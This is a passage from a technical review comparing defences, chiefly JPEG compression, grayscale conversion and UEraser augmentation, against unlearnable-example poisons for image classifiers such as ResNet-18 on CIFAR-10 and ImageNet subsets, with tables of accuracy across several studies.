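ISS compresses only the training images, so the test images look different from those the network trained on. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a version that compresses both the training and test images, and found no substantial difference in most cases.

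For JPEG, however, the second version was worse. Accuracy fell from 85.38% to 79.56% on clean data and by 2.4 to 10 points on the twelve poisons. Apparently, a network trained on heavily compressed images can still benefit from the sharper detail in uncompressed ones.

Converting the test images to grayscale had mixed results. It changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on clean data and raised it by 13 points on HYPO images, but lowered it by 9 points on Deep Confuse and NTGA and by 19 points on REM. A trainer who uses JPEG is therefore better off leaving the test images as they are, and one who uses grayscale has no clear reason to convert them.

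### The 2026 re-test

Zhu and colleagues tested ISS on newer poisons, including stable error-minimizing noise (SEM), GUE and their own MI-UE, which all appeared after ISS. Accuracy was between 80.84% and 83.10% on eight poisons and 82.50% on TAP, all within 2 points of the 82.71% reached with ISS on clean images. The central claim of the 2023 paper therefore holds for these newer poisons at the usual budget, although none of them was made specifically to survive compression.

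Almost all of the remaining loss in accuracy comes from the defence, since ordinary training on clean images gave 94.45%. Adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 (AT-8) did slightly better than ISS on clean images and on the older poisons in the study (by 1.8 points on EM, for example), but it did almost 11 points worse on MI-UE.

Zhu and colleagues, who attribute the effect of poisons to a reduction in mutual information, also measured that reduction under ISS. MI-UE reduced mutual information by 0.0732, about a third of its reduction with ordinary training. Harmless random noise also reduced it by 0.0350 under ISS, so some of the reduction that MI-UE still causes may not affect accuracy.

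### How strongly to compress

A higher JPEG quality keeps more of the picture but also more of the noise. The 2023 paper concludes that milder compression gives worse results, but its figures support this for only seven of the eleven poisons compared. The table shows accuracy at two quality settings in three studies. Cai and colleagues combined JPEG with their low-pass filter.

| Poison | Liu and colleagues, quality 10 (%) | Quality 30 (%) | Zhu and colleagues, quality 10 (%) | Quality 30 (%) | Cai and colleagues, quality 10 (%) | Quality 30 (%) |
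|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 85.38 | 89.49 | 83.12 | 88.17 | 82.24 | 85.05 |
| HYPO | 85.45 | 89.14 | – | – | – | – |
| TAP | 83.87 | 84.82 | – | – | – | – |
| SEP | 84.37 | 87.57 | – | – | – | – |
| AR | 85.15 | 89.17 | 82.83 | 88.41 | – | – |
| EM | 81.50 | 70.48 | 82.94 | 86.30 | 81.93 | 76.37 |
| REM | 82.28 | 77.73 | 82.20 | 85.24 | – | – |
| NTGA | 69.49 | 66.83 | 79.38 | 81.50 | – | – |
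| Deep Confuse | 81.84 | 79.35 | – | – | – | – |
| ShortcutGen | 79.49 | 77.15 | – | – | – | – |
| LSP | 78.69 | 42.11 | – | – | 82.03 | 81.59 |
| OPS | 82.53 | 79.01 | – | – | – | – |
| GUE | – | – | 83.00 | 88.06 | 78.88 | 74.53 |
| TUE | – | – | 83.23 | 86.38 | 59.53 | 54.10 |
| MI-UE | – | – | 81.93 | 84.99 | – | – |

In the 2023 results, HYPO, TAP, SEP and AR, which all have fine-grained noise, gave higher accuracy at quality 30 than under stronger compression. This fits the frequency account, because mild compression removes most fine noise and stronger compression then only damages the picture. Removing smooth noise requires the coarser rounding that stronger compression applies.

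LSP had the largest loss, from 78.69% to 42.11%, and a rough calculation shows why. On CIFAR-10, its 8 by 8 patches line up with JPEG's blocks, so in the brightness channel each patch mainly changes the block's average, which JPEG stores as a single coefficient. An L2 budget of 1, or about 4.6 intensity levels per pixel value, changes that coefficient by about 37. At quality 10, JPEG rounds the coefficient to a multiple of 80, so the noise changes the rounded value in fewer than half of the blocks. At quality 30 the rounding step is only 27, so the noise changes the rounded value in every block.

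In their re-test, however, Zhu and colleagues found higher accuracy at quality 30 than at quality 10 for all seven poisons they compared, including the smooth ones. Accuracy at quality 30 was also higher than with AT-8 for every poison except NTGA and REM.

The studies disagree most clearly about EM. Increasing quality from 10 to 30 lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2023 and by 6 points in Cai and colleagues' tests, but raised it by 3 points in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The results may differ because the surrogates were at different stages of training, which would change the frequency of the noise, or because training was much longer in the re-test. Nobody has varied either factor on its own.

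The disagreement about TUE is larger and appears even at quality 10, where one 2026 study measured 83.23% accuracy and the other 59.53%. The low-pass filter in the second study is unlikely to explain this, since accuracy on clean images differed by less than one percentage point. The studies may have used different versions of the poison, so a good result against one version does not guarantee protection against another.

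Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy 2 to 4 points higher at quality 20 than at quality 10, both on clean images and on all seven poisons. In tests by Cai and colleagues, raising the quality from 10 to 20 increased clean accuracy by 2.2 points and changed accuracy on EM, LSP, TUE and GUE by less than 2 points. But it reduced accuracy by 9 points on PUE, a poison with a theoretical guarantee, and by 19 points on FUSE, which its designers built to withstand the removal of any range of frequencies. A trainer who expects only older poisons can therefore use quality 20 to recover some clean accuracy at little risk, but quality 10 protects better against the newer PUE and FUSE.

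## Poisons and conditions that limit compression

JPEG compression at quality 10 brings CIFAR-10 accuracy to roughly 80% on nearly every poison within the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. It does much worse when the poisoner doubles the budget, blurs the images or shifts their colours, and its results on larger photographs vary widely between studies. The strongest evidence that a poison within the usual budget can resist compression comes from a single study.

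### Poisons adapted to compression

Liu and colleagues tested whether a poisoner who knows about image shortcut squeezing (ISS) can get around it. For error-minimizing noise (EM), they added grayscale conversion, JPEG compression or both to the loop that optimises the noise. For linearly separable perturbations (LSP), they enlarged the uniform patches from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16 pixels, which leaves JPEG less fine detail to remove. They also gave the three colour channels identical values, so that grayscale conversion would leave the noise intact.

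| Poison | Budget | No defence (%) | Grayscale (%) | JPEG (%) | Grayscale and JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 8/255 | 21.05 | 93.01 | 81.50 | 83.06 |
| EM adapted to grayscale | 8/255 | 17.81 | 16.60 | 76.71 | 74.16 |
| EM adapted to JPEG | 8/255 | 17.11 | 89.18 | 83.11 | 82.85 |
| EM adapted to both | 8/255 | 48.93 | 46.29 | 69.48 | 66.26 |
| EM | 16/255 | 19.32 | 80.60 | 84.32 | 82.12 |
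| EM adapted to grayscale | 16/255 | 10.01 | 12.14 | 50.14 | 52.07 |
| EM adapted to JPEG | 16/255 | 21.63 | 64.83 | 68.21 | 81.22 |
| EM adapted to both | 16/255 | 19.71 | 22.68 | 28.94 | 30.51 |
| LSP | L2, 1 | 19.07 | 82.47 | 83.01 | 79.05 |
| LSP adapted to both | L2, 1 | 93.01 | 90.34 | 84.38 | 82.13 |

Grayscale compression is easy to evade. When EM noise was adapted to it, accuracy with grayscale was only 16.60%. The adapted noise was also slightly stronger than ordinary EM noise when no defence was used, but JPEG compression still restored accuracy to 76.71%.

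Adapting EM to JPEG at 8/255 did not help the poisoner, as accuracy under JPEG was slightly higher than with ordinary EM. The rounding step in JPEG is probably the cause. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the poisoner's optimiser has no useful gradient to follow. Liu and colleagues therefore used a smooth approximation of JPEG, but real rounding can still remove noise that survives the approximation. They also tried running real JPEG forwards and using an approximation only to calculate the gradient, but accuracy was still 83.70%. They suggest that a poisoner may need to optimise against several quality settings at once.

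Adapting EM to both operations lowered accuracy under JPEG to 69.48%, but the poison became much weaker against a trainer with no defence, where accuracy was 48.93%. The adapted LSP noise stopped working altogether. With 16 by 16 patches and identical channels, the noise in a 32 by 32 image consists of only four numbers, compared with 48 in the original method. Each number shifts the brightness of one quarter of the image by a few levels, which is far less than the variation between photographs of the same class.

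At 16/255, EM adapted to both ISS operations held accuracy to 28.94% under JPEG and 30.51% under the combination, and without a defence it was as strong as ordinary EM. These results contradict Liu and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive poisons fall short against ISS, which they say also holds at 16/255. It is uncertain how much adaptation strengthened the poison, because the paper gives two results for ordinary EM at this budget, 84.32% in this experiment and 63.44% in another. Even compared with the lower figure, adaptation reduced accuracy by 34 points.

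### Why noise that survives is weak or visible

JPEG's rounding explains why the budget matters so much. Adding m levels to every pixel of an 8 by 8 block changes the coefficient for the block's average brightness by 8m, and at quality 10 JPEG rounds that coefficient to a multiple of 80. The rounded value therefore changes in about 80% of blocks when m is 8, a change of 64, and in every block when m is 16, a change of 128.

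Raising the amplitude of fine noise does not help it survive JPEG in the same way. Doubling a chessboard pattern from ±8 to ±16 raises its largest DCT coefficient from 52.6 to 105. That is still less than half the rounding step of 255, so JPEG rounds the coefficient to zero and removes the pattern from a plain grey block.

A poisoner who expects JPEG therefore has to use smooth patterns. But brightness and colour vary widely between ordinary photographs, so a faint smooth pattern is a less reliable clue to the label than fine noise. A stronger pattern solves that problem but is easier to see. Cai and colleagues found that larger perturbations made their poison more effective but visibly degraded the images.

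### Larger budgets

Two studies tested JPEG and grayscale on CIFAR-10 images poisoned with larger budgets. Qin and colleagues increased the L2 budget of LSP from 1.30 to 1.74 and that of autoregressive noise (AR) from 1.00 to 1.50. They raised the budget of the other poisons in the table from 8/255 to 16/255.

| Poison | Study | JPEG, usual budget (%) | JPEG, larger budget (%) | Grayscale, larger budget (%) |
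|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | Liu and colleagues | 81.50 | 63.44 | 60.85 |
| EM | Qin and colleagues | 80.72 | 55.96 | 76.76 |
| REM | Liu and colleagues | 82.28 | 76.59 | 42.85 |
| REM | Qin and colleagues | 85.44 | 80.07 | 83.65 |
| LSP | Qin and colleagues | 80.14 | 42.83 | 37.60 |
| AR | Qin and colleagues | 84.75 | 78.24 | 26.10 |
| HYPO | Liu and colleagues | 85.45 | 85.07 | 45.38 |
| TAP | Liu and colleagues | 83.87 | 84.19 | 6.94 |
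| SEP | Liu and colleagues | 84.37 | 84.35 | 5.70 |

The results broadly fit the rounding calculation. Doubling the budget hardly affected JPEG's results on HYPO, TAP and SEP, whose noise is fine-grained. It lowered accuracy on EM, whose noise is smooth, by 18 points in one study and 25 in the other.

LSP fell the most, although its budget grew by only a third. An L2 length of 1.74 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image comes to 8 levels per value, so on average this noise stayed within the usual L-infinity limit. At that length, the noise changes the rounded brightness in roughly 80% of blocks, compared with 60% at 1.30. Cai and colleagues also matched LSP to a budget of 8/255, but measured 82.03% with JPEG at quality 10, perhaps because their low-pass filter weakened the edges between LSP's patches.

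Adversarial training does better than JPEG on some of these stronger poisons. In Qin and colleagues' tests at the larger budgets, it reached 77.82% on EM and 77.92% on LSP, but in Liu and colleagues' tests it did slightly worse than JPEG on EM, at 61.58%.

### Other datasets

On CIFAR-100, JPEG removes most of the poison but greatly lowers accuracy on clean images. Liu and colleagues measured 77.44% accuracy with ordinary training on clean data and 57.79% with JPEG, a loss of almost 20 points. Apart from an implausible figure for TAP, accuracy with JPEG was between 53.49% and 58.94% on every poison, so most of the loss comes from the defence rather than the poison. Telling a hundred classes apart probably depends more on the details that heavy compression discards. Grayscale lowered clean accuracy by less than 6 points and gave 67.46% accuracy on EM images, but only 2.10% on SEP.

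Qin and colleagues tested four poisons on SVHN, a dataset of photographed digits. JPEG compression worked against all four, with accuracy between 84.06% and 92.46%. Grayscale raised accuracy to 65.66% on EM, but gave only 19.59% on REM, 16.90% on LSP and 10.00% on AR. In the same study, grayscale reached 92.27% on REM images from CIFAR-10, so its success against REM did not carry over to SVHN.

Results on larger photographs are harder to interpret. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a third set, on a 100-class part of ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18.

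| Training data | Study | No defence (%) | Grayscale (%) | JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Liu and colleagues | 62.04 | 58.24 | 58.20 |
| EM | Liu and colleagues | 31.52 | 49.78 | 49.88 |
| EM | Qin and colleagues | 2.94 | 12.20 | 31.73 |
| EM | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 2.80 | 41.72 | 41.12 |
| REM | Liu and colleagues | 11.12 | 44.70 | 18.16 |
| REM | Qin and colleagues | 3.66 | 3.95 | 40.98 |
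| REM | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 20.93 | 41.55 | 24.23 |
| LSP | Liu and colleagues | 26.32 | 31.42 | 30.78 |
| LSP | Qin and colleagues | 38.52 | 25.18 | 36.83 |
| LSP | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 19.39 | 50.17 | 52.35 |
| TAP | Liu and colleagues | 24.64 | 24.30 | 44.74 |

Compression lowers clean accuracy by only about 4 points here, but it leaves much more of the poison's effect than it does on CIFAR-10. In Liu and colleagues' tests, accuracy with JPEG compression was 58.20% on clean images and at most 49.88% on images with any of these four poisons.

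The size of the photographs may be part of the reason. JPEG divides a 32 by 32 image into 16 brightness blocks and a 224 by 224 image into 784. A pattern that changes slowly across a large photograph is nearly flat within each block, and JPEG preserves flat patterns relatively well. The rounding errors also differ from block to block, so a network can average them out over hundreds of blocks.

For REM, two studies found that grayscale restored over 40% and JPEG less than 25%, while Qin and colleagues found almost exactly the reverse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained each model three times, and their REM results for both methods had standard deviations of about 2 points or less, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of nearly 40 points between studies. The studies more likely made different versions of the noise. Without some clean images to test on, a trainer working with large photographs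 cannot reliably choose between grayscale and JPEG against REM.

### Blur as a poison

CUDA blurs all the images of a class with the same small filter and sets no fixed limit on how much an image can change. In tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on CUDA images reached 25.48% accuracy with no defence, 22.89% with grayscale and 43.31% with JPEG. With JPEG, accuracy on the other eleven existing poisons in the study was between 78.91% and 81.58%.

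A rough calculation shows why JPEG leaves much of the blur intact. Averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours weakens a pattern that repeats about every five pixels by about 40%. If the pattern's strength in a block is 240, the blur reduces it by about 99, to 141, whereas added noise of at most 8 levels could change it by no more than 58. At quality 10, JPEG rounds this strength to a multiple of 80, so the original stays at 240, the blurred version becomes 160, and the blurred class still differs from the sharp one after compression.

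COIN, a defence designed for convolution-based poisons such as CUDA, applies random matrix transformations to the images. In the same tests, it raised accuracy on CUDA images to 72.02% with a ResNet-18 and 73.48% with a VGG-19. However, it is a poor general defence because accuracy stayed low on some other poisons, such as EM (19.49%) and LSP (24.68%), although it reached 78% to 82% on TAP, the one-pixel shortcut (OPS) and URP, another older poison. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not report results for COIN combined with JPEG.

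CUDA's resistance depends on changes larger than 8/255, since it hardly works as a poison within that limit. When Liu, Chen and Zhang tested it at 8/255, grayscale lowered accuracy from 87.45% to 80.86%.

### Poisons designed to be more robust

Most recent poisons remain vulnerable to compression. In Zhu and colleagues' 2026 tests, ISS restored accuracy to more than 80% on eight poisons. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' results support this for the eleven poisons other than CUDA, including stable error-minimizing noise (SEM), GUE and DH (a 2024 poison designed for robustness).

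Three newer poisons are claimed to be more resistant. The table compares each with EM under the same defence on CIFAR-10. The only results for each poison come from its designers.

| New poison | Limit on changes | Defence | EM (%) | New poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIL | 8/255 | JPEG, quality 10 | 80.94 | 76.71 |
| FUSE | 8/255 | low-pass filter and JPEG, quality 10 | 81.93 | 54.56 |
| DUNE | 8/255 plus a colour shift | JPEG, ISS default (quality 10) | 78.91 | 28.88 |
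| DUNE | 8/255 plus a colour shift | colour normalisation and JPEG | 79.51 | 67.97 |

PIL, a poison made with a linear classifier, resists only mild compression. Liu, Chen and Zhang measured 35.26% accuracy at quality 90, 58.37% at quality 30 and 67.89% at quality 20. At quality 10, accuracy reached 76.71%, about 7 points below the 83.90% for clean images with the same compression. NTGA, a poison from 2021, lowered accuracy slightly more at that setting, to 74.64%. Adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 also worked well against PIL, with 79.25% accuracy on poisoned images and 80.59% on clean ones.

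In the same experiments, milder compression was less effective even against older poisons. Raising the quality from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy from 79.34% to 54.04% on LSP and from 80.94% to 72.50% on EM. Cai and colleagues had found changes of less than 2 points for both, so quality 20 is riskier than their results suggest.

**FUSE.** Cai and colleagues train a generator network to produce noise that works at every spatial frequency. At each step, they remove a randomly chosen band of frequencies from the poisoned image, and the noise must still lower a surrogate's training loss. They also reward noise whose energy is spread widely. If P(u, v) is the share of the noise's energy at frequency (u, v), the generator tries to increase the entropy

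H = −Σ P(u, v) log P(u, v).

This is largest when every frequency has the same share. A further term encourages the smooth and fine parts of the image to mislead the surrogate in the same way. Randomly removing frequencies matters most. Without it, accuracy after a low-pass filter rose from 10.13% to 57.35%.

FUSE still loses much of its strength under heavy JPEG compression. With the low-pass filter, accuracy was 10.98% at quality 90, 31.60% at quality 30 and 54.56% at quality 10, where clean images gave 82.24%. The paper's image-quality figures imply that FUSE changes a typical pixel value by only about 3 levels. Even if that change were all smooth brightness noise, it would alter the rounded value in only about a third of blocks at quality 10.

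FUSE also had little advantage in this test over two older poisons, PUE and TUE, on which accuracy at quality 10 was 54.84% and 59.53%. Zhu and colleagues measured far higher accuracy on TUE at the same quality, so accuracy on FUSE might also be higher in another laboratory. FUSE appeared much stronger on 100 ImageNet classes, where accuracy at quality 10 was 5.70%, compared with 54.60% on clean images.

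The paper's results for adversarial training are even more surprising. It reports 10.80% accuracy on FUSE images, compared with 70.56% in Zhu and colleagues' tests of MI-UE, a poison with the same budget. If the training radius was at least 8/255, Tao and colleagues' theorem implies an adversarial error of at least 89% on new poisoned images, which would mean that adversarial training failed almost completely.

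The comparison figures for clean, EM, LSP and AR images match those of Liu and colleagues to the second decimal, which suggests that Cai and colleagues copied them rather than repeating the experiments. If so, the FUSE experiments may have used different training settings. An independent test with a stated radius would settle whether FUSE defeats adversarial training.

DUNE, the dual-branch poison of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, has two parts. The first is ordinary noise of up to 8/255 that pushes each image towards the class three places further along the list of classes. The second adds one constant to the red values, another to the green and a third to the blue, with different constants for each class. The researchers optimise both parts against five saved versions of a surrogate network.

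The colour shift accounts for most of DUNE's resistance to JPEG. With the noise alone, JPEG restored accuracy to about 80.7%. With the colour shift alone, also optimised against several surrogates, accuracy after JPEG was 31.93%, close to the result for the full poison.

The optimiser limits this colour shift by penalising poor scores on three measures of similarity to the original image, rather than by capping it at 8/255. One measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, adds no penalty at 20 decibels or more, which corresponds to a typical change of up to 25 levels per value, though the other two may impose a tighter limit. A brightness shift of 25 levels changes a block's flat pattern by 200, or two and a half rounding steps at quality 10, so JPEG preserves most of it.

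A trainer can remove a constant shift by subtracting each colour channel's average from every image. If c is the constant added to a channel x, then

(x + c) − mean(x + c) = x − mean(x),

so c disappears. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of normalisation, followed by JPEG, and accuracy on DUNE images rose from 28.88% to 67.97%. The shift may not disappear completely because some pixels reach 0 or 255 and cannot move any further. On the six older poisons they tested, the combination gave about 79% to 82%, close to the results with JPEG alone.

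Trying to hide the shift by adding random colour shifts and random pixel noise to the training images worked less well, and accuracy stayed below 30%. Of the seven existing defences in the main comparison, ECLIPSE, which cleans the images with a diffusion model, did best on CIFAR-10, with 57.49% accuracy. DUNE therefore appears strong partly because the standard defences do not include a simple colour correction.

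DUNE and FUSE appeared at the same conference in 2026 and cite each other, but neither tests the other's poison. Colour normalisation might do little against FUSE because its noise is not a constant shift.

*Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines a poison with a hidden watermark. Every image in a class receives the same noise, which the owner can send to authorised users so they can subtract it. If someone leaks the cleaned images, the watermark still identifies the owner. Simply adding a poison to a watermarked image raised the error rate in reading the watermark from 0.39% to 7.51%, so the researchers train a second reader for images that still contain the noise.

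They include JPEG compression in the method and claim that this makes both the watermark and the poison more robust. A watermark that survives JPEG is weak evidence that the poison does too, because the watermark reader is a network trained to find one particular signal, however faint, whereas a poison has to be easier to learn than the picture itself. Liu and colleagues tried and failed to adapt EM to JPEG at 8/255, which is another reason to test the two claims separately.

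## Augmentations chosen to maximise the training loss

Mixup, cutout and CutMix recover little of the accuracy lost to most poisons, but much harsher augmentation can recover nearly all of it. UEraser, introduced by Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) in *Learning the Unlearnable*, distorts each training image in several ways and trains on the version with the highest loss. It reached 93.38% accuracy on error-minimizing (EM) noise, 1.4 points below ordinary training on clean data. Later studies also found large gains on EM and autoregressive noise (AR), but results on robust error-minimizing noise (REM) differ by more than 20 points.

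### How UEraser works

The trainer combines channel shuffling with two other distortions. The plasma transform changes brightness or contrast in a random, cloud-like pattern. TrivialAugment picks one common operation, such as a rotation or a change of sharpness, and applies it at a random strength. On CIFAR-10, training works as follows:

1. The trainer makes five randomly distorted versions of each image.
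2. The trainer computes the network's loss on all five, using the image's original label.
3. The trainer keeps the version with the highest loss and discards the other four.
4. The trainer updates the network on the versions kept.
5. After 50 epochs, the trainer makes only one random version per image and continues to epoch 200.

In the first 50 epochs, this approximates the objective

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max L( f(T(x̂ᵢ); θ), yᵢ ), with the maximum taken over every distortion T in the pool.

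A network that has learned the shortcut has a low loss whenever the noise is still recognisable, so a high loss often means the distortion has hidden the noise. If a random distortion hides the noise 30% of the time, at least one of five versions will hide it for about 83% of the images (1 − 0.7⁵). The rule can also select a version in which the picture itself is unrecognisable, since that raises the loss too. Qin and colleagues warn that making more than five versions can destabilise the start of training.

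Adversarial training also uses the hardest version of each image, but it limits how far each pixel value can move, usually to 8 steps out of 255. Channel shuffling can turn a pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 100 and 50 into one with 50, 200 and 100, which moves the red value by 150 steps but keeps the object's shape. But UEraser has no guarantee like the one for adversarial training, because its pool of augmentations generally doesn't include the change that exactly cancels the poison.

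Mixup chooses its partner image and blending weight without regard to the loss, so it keeps blends in which the noise still predicts the label. Like UEraser, MaxUp trains on the augmented copy with the highest loss, but Borgnia and colleagues used only cutout to make the copies when they tested it against a targeted poison.

### What the pool and the selection contribute

Most of UEraser's benefit comes from how strongly it distorts the images. Qin and colleagues also tested UEraser-Lite, which makes one random version of each image throughout training, without using the loss to choose it.

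| Poison | Crops and flips (%) | UEraser-Lite (%) | UEraser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 21.24 | 90.78 | 93.38 |
| REM | 33.12 | 85.49 | 91.02 |
| HYPO | 72.12 | 85.67 | 87.59 |
| LSP | 14.95 | 84.92 | 85.07 |
| AR | 12.04 | 92.08 | 93.16 |

Selecting the hardest version added 5.5 points on REM and less than 3 on the other poisons. UEraser-Max, a variant that continues the selection throughout training, helped more on linearly separable perturbations (LSP), raising accuracy to 91.79% after 200 epochs and 94.95% after 300. On EM, UEraser-Max reached 92.12% after 200 epochs, slightly less than UEraser, and 95.24% after 300.

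The three distortions work far better together than separately. Without loss selection, accuracy on EM images was 29.48% with plasma alone, 48.81% with TrivialAugment alone and 48.05% with both. Adding channel shuffling raised these figures to 62.17%, 69.24% and 90.78% respectively. EM noise is smooth and differs between colour channels, so channel shuffling probably disrupts its colours while plasma hides what remains under a much stronger smooth pattern.

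Dang and colleagues attribute a similar difference to the order of the operations. They write that UEraser scores 83.88% on EM when channel shuffling comes first, then plasma and TrivialAugment, but 69.24% when the operations are poorly ordered. They report no experiment for the lower figure, which exactly matches Qin and colleagues' score for channel shuffling and TrivialAugment without plasma. Dang and colleagues therefore seem to have mistaken leaving out plasma for a change of order. Their comparison also mixes results from two studies, since the 83.88% comes from their own training run.

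Swapping the order of channel shuffling and plasma probably would not have a large effect. If the plasma pattern treats all three colours alike, either order produces the same range of images. The position of TrivialAugment could matter more, because some of its operations treat the colour channels differently.

### Results in later studies

The table compares UEraser's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in five studies, all with a ResNet-18. The second column of scores is for UEraser-Max and comes from APBench, whose five authors also designed UEraser.

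| Training data | Qin and colleagues (%) | Qin and colleagues, APBench (%) | Zhu, Yu and Gao (%) | Zhu and colleagues, 2026 (%) | Dang and colleagues, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.66 | – | – | 93.28 | 91.93 |
| EM | 93.38 | 93.61 | 86.37 | 91.41 | 83.88 |
| AR | 93.16 | 90.12 | 87.21 | 93.32 | 89.36 |
| NTGA | – | 86.78 | 82.15 | 93.39 | 90.21 |
| TUE | – | – | 75.96 | 92.60 | – |
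| REM | 91.02 | 92.43 | 78.39 | 69.63 | – |
| TAP | – | 79.05 | – | 70.65 | 88.39 |
| SEM | – | – | – | 70.53 | – |
| MI-UE | – | – | – | 67.14 | – |

UEraser worked well against EM, AR and NTGA in every study that tested them. In the 2026 re-test by Zhu and colleagues, accuracy with UEraser was much lower, between 67% and 71%, on REM, stable error-minimizing noise (SEM), MI-UE and targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP). Compression restored accuracy to more than 80% on all four in the same study.

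The training settings differ considerably. Qin and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, the default in APBench is 0.1, and the general setting in the 2026 re-test is 0.5. Zhu and colleagues do not state which variant of UEraser they ran, but this is unlikely to explain their REM result, because even UEraser-Lite reached 85.49% in the original tests. A faulty implementation also seems unlikely, since the same re-test reached 91% to 93% on EM, AR, NTGA and TUE.

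The higher learning rate may help the network learn some shortcuts before the augmentation can suppress them, though it would have to affect REM much more than EM. The studies may also have used different versions of the REM noise. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one setting at a time.

Dang and colleagues used settings similar to the original ones, but their EM score was 9.5 points lower. They also trained for 200 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.01, and selected the hardest versions for the first 50 epochs. However, they lowered the learning rate during training and limited the size of the gradients, which may account for some of the difference.

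Both REM scores above 90% come from UEraser's designers. The two lower scores come from one paper that proposes a rival defence and another that proposes a new poison, and two researchers worked on both. Until an independent group repeats the test, a trainer who expects REM would be safer planning for the lower figures.

The TAP results could reflect the fine grain of TAP's noise, which a smooth plasma pattern may leave intact and channel shuffling alone does not weaken. But AR noise also has a fine texture, and UEraser reaches at least 87% on it in every study. Zhu, Yu and Gao measured only 47.46% on error-maximizing noise, which is closely related to TAP, while Dang and colleagues measured 88.39% on TAP.

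### Larger budgets, adaptive poisons and other datasets

UEraser does better than JPEG compression against strong, smooth noise. In APBench, UEraser-Max reached 88.09% on EM with the budget doubled to 16/255, compared with 55.96% for JPEG, and 87.20% on LSP with the L2 budget raised to 1.74, compared with 42.83% for JPEG. Both defences reached about 80% on REM at 16/255. On AR with an L2 budget of 1.50, UEraser-Max reached 68.42%, 10 points below JPEG.

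Qin and colleagues also adapted EM to UEraser by applying UEraser's distortions while optimising the noise. Including plasma and channel shuffling worked best, but UEraser still reached 89.07% accuracy, 4 points less than on ordinary EM. UEraser-Lite lost 8 points. Including all three distortions weakened the poison, raising accuracy without a defence to 44.26%. These results are encouraging, but Qin and colleagues designed the defence themselves and adapted only EM, which is not among the poisons that resist UEraser best.

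UEraser also works well on small images with more classes. On CIFAR-100, it reached 68% to 71% accuracy on EM, LSP and AR, compared with 74.83% for ordinary training on clean data. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, it reached 71.47% on EM and 63.87% on LSP, compared with 78.67% for clean training.

Larger photographs are harder to defend. In APBench, UEraser-Max scored 44.07% on EM, 42.14% on REM and 63.28% on LSP with images from 100 ImageNet classes. JPEG compression scored lower on all three, but only by about a point on REM.

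A trainer can also start from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. When Qin and colleagues fine-tuned such a ResNet-18 on EM images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, accuracy was 66% without a defence and about 95% with UEraser. With neither pretraining nor UEraser, accuracy on the enlarged images was 34%, so most of the gain without UEraser came from pretraining.

### Training time and clean accuracy

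UEraser lowers clean accuracy much less than AT-8 or heavy JPEG compression, each of which reduces it by about 9 points or more on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues measured a drop of 1.1 points with UEraser and 0.8 with UEraser-Lite. In the 2026 re-test, the drop with UEraser was 1.2 points.

Strong augmentation slows learning, however. Qin and colleagues report that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 converges in about 60 epochs, whereas UEraser-Lite needs more than 150. A rough way to compare training methods is to count how many times the network processes each image, treating each distorted version or adversarial step as one full pass.

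| Method | Epochs | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60 | 60 |
| UEraser-Lite | 200 | 200 |
| UEraser | 200 | 400 |
| Adversarial training, seven steps | 100 | 800 |
| UEraser-Max | 300 | 1,500 |

By this count, UEraser needs half the computation of adversarial training, and UEraser-Max nearly twice as much. The count probably overstates UEraser's computation, because the trainer can find the hardest version from the losses alone, without working backwards through the network for all five. The trainer can also process the five versions at the same time, while adversarial steps have to run one after another.

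### Strong augmentation with noise from a small network

Zhu, Yu and Gao's less compute-intensive alternative to adversarial training also uses strong augmentation, combined with noise computed on a two-layer network. Unlike adversarial training, it needs only one set of perturbations, made before the main training begins. Computing the noise on the small network was more than three times as fast as on a ResNet-18.

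The augmentation is meant to hide the shortcut from simple networks. Without augmentation, a two-layer network fitted 99.77% of EM-poisoned images but only 57.33% of clean ones. With strong augmentation, it fitted 27.28% of the poisoned images and 27.41% of the clean ones, so the poison no longer made the images easier to learn.

The table shows test accuracy with each part of the method and with both. Region-16 is a class-wise poison made of 16 uniform patches.

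| Poison | Noise only (%) | Augmentation only (%) | Both (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-16 | 56.35 | 77.20 | 93.51 | 85.78 |
| EM | 10.72 | 75.62 | 88.01 | 84.00 |
| NTGA | 17.96 | 78.48 | 89.00 | 84.19 |
| TUE | 90.07 | 73.80 | 92.76 | 83.94 |
| EntF | 48.15 | 90.84 | 88.17 | 73.61 |
| AR | 14.57 | 75.81 | 80.20 | 85.25 |
| REM | 25.69 | 79.21 | 79.28 | 81.06 |
| Error-maximizing | 28.74 | 56.96 | 61.19 | 84.75 |

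The combination beats adversarial training on five of the eight poisons and UEraser on all but AR. Noise alone achieves little against most of the poisons, but adding it to augmentation raises accuracy by more than 10 points on EM and NTGA, though not at all on REM. The combination's main weakness is against error-maximizing poisons, where its accuracy is more than 23 points below that of adversarial training. Zhu, Yu and Gao acknowledge that a better defence is needed there.

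### Searching for distortions with gradients

UEraser tries distortions at random, which becomes inefficient as the pool grows. Dang and colleagues instead use gradients to search a pool of 17 or 18 operations. Once their surrogate f has learned the shortcut, they keep it fixed and adjust the distortion T to maximise

L( f(T(x̂)), y ) − 0.1 × ‖φ(T(x̂)) − φ(x̂)‖² − 0.1 × ‖T(x̂) − x̂‖².

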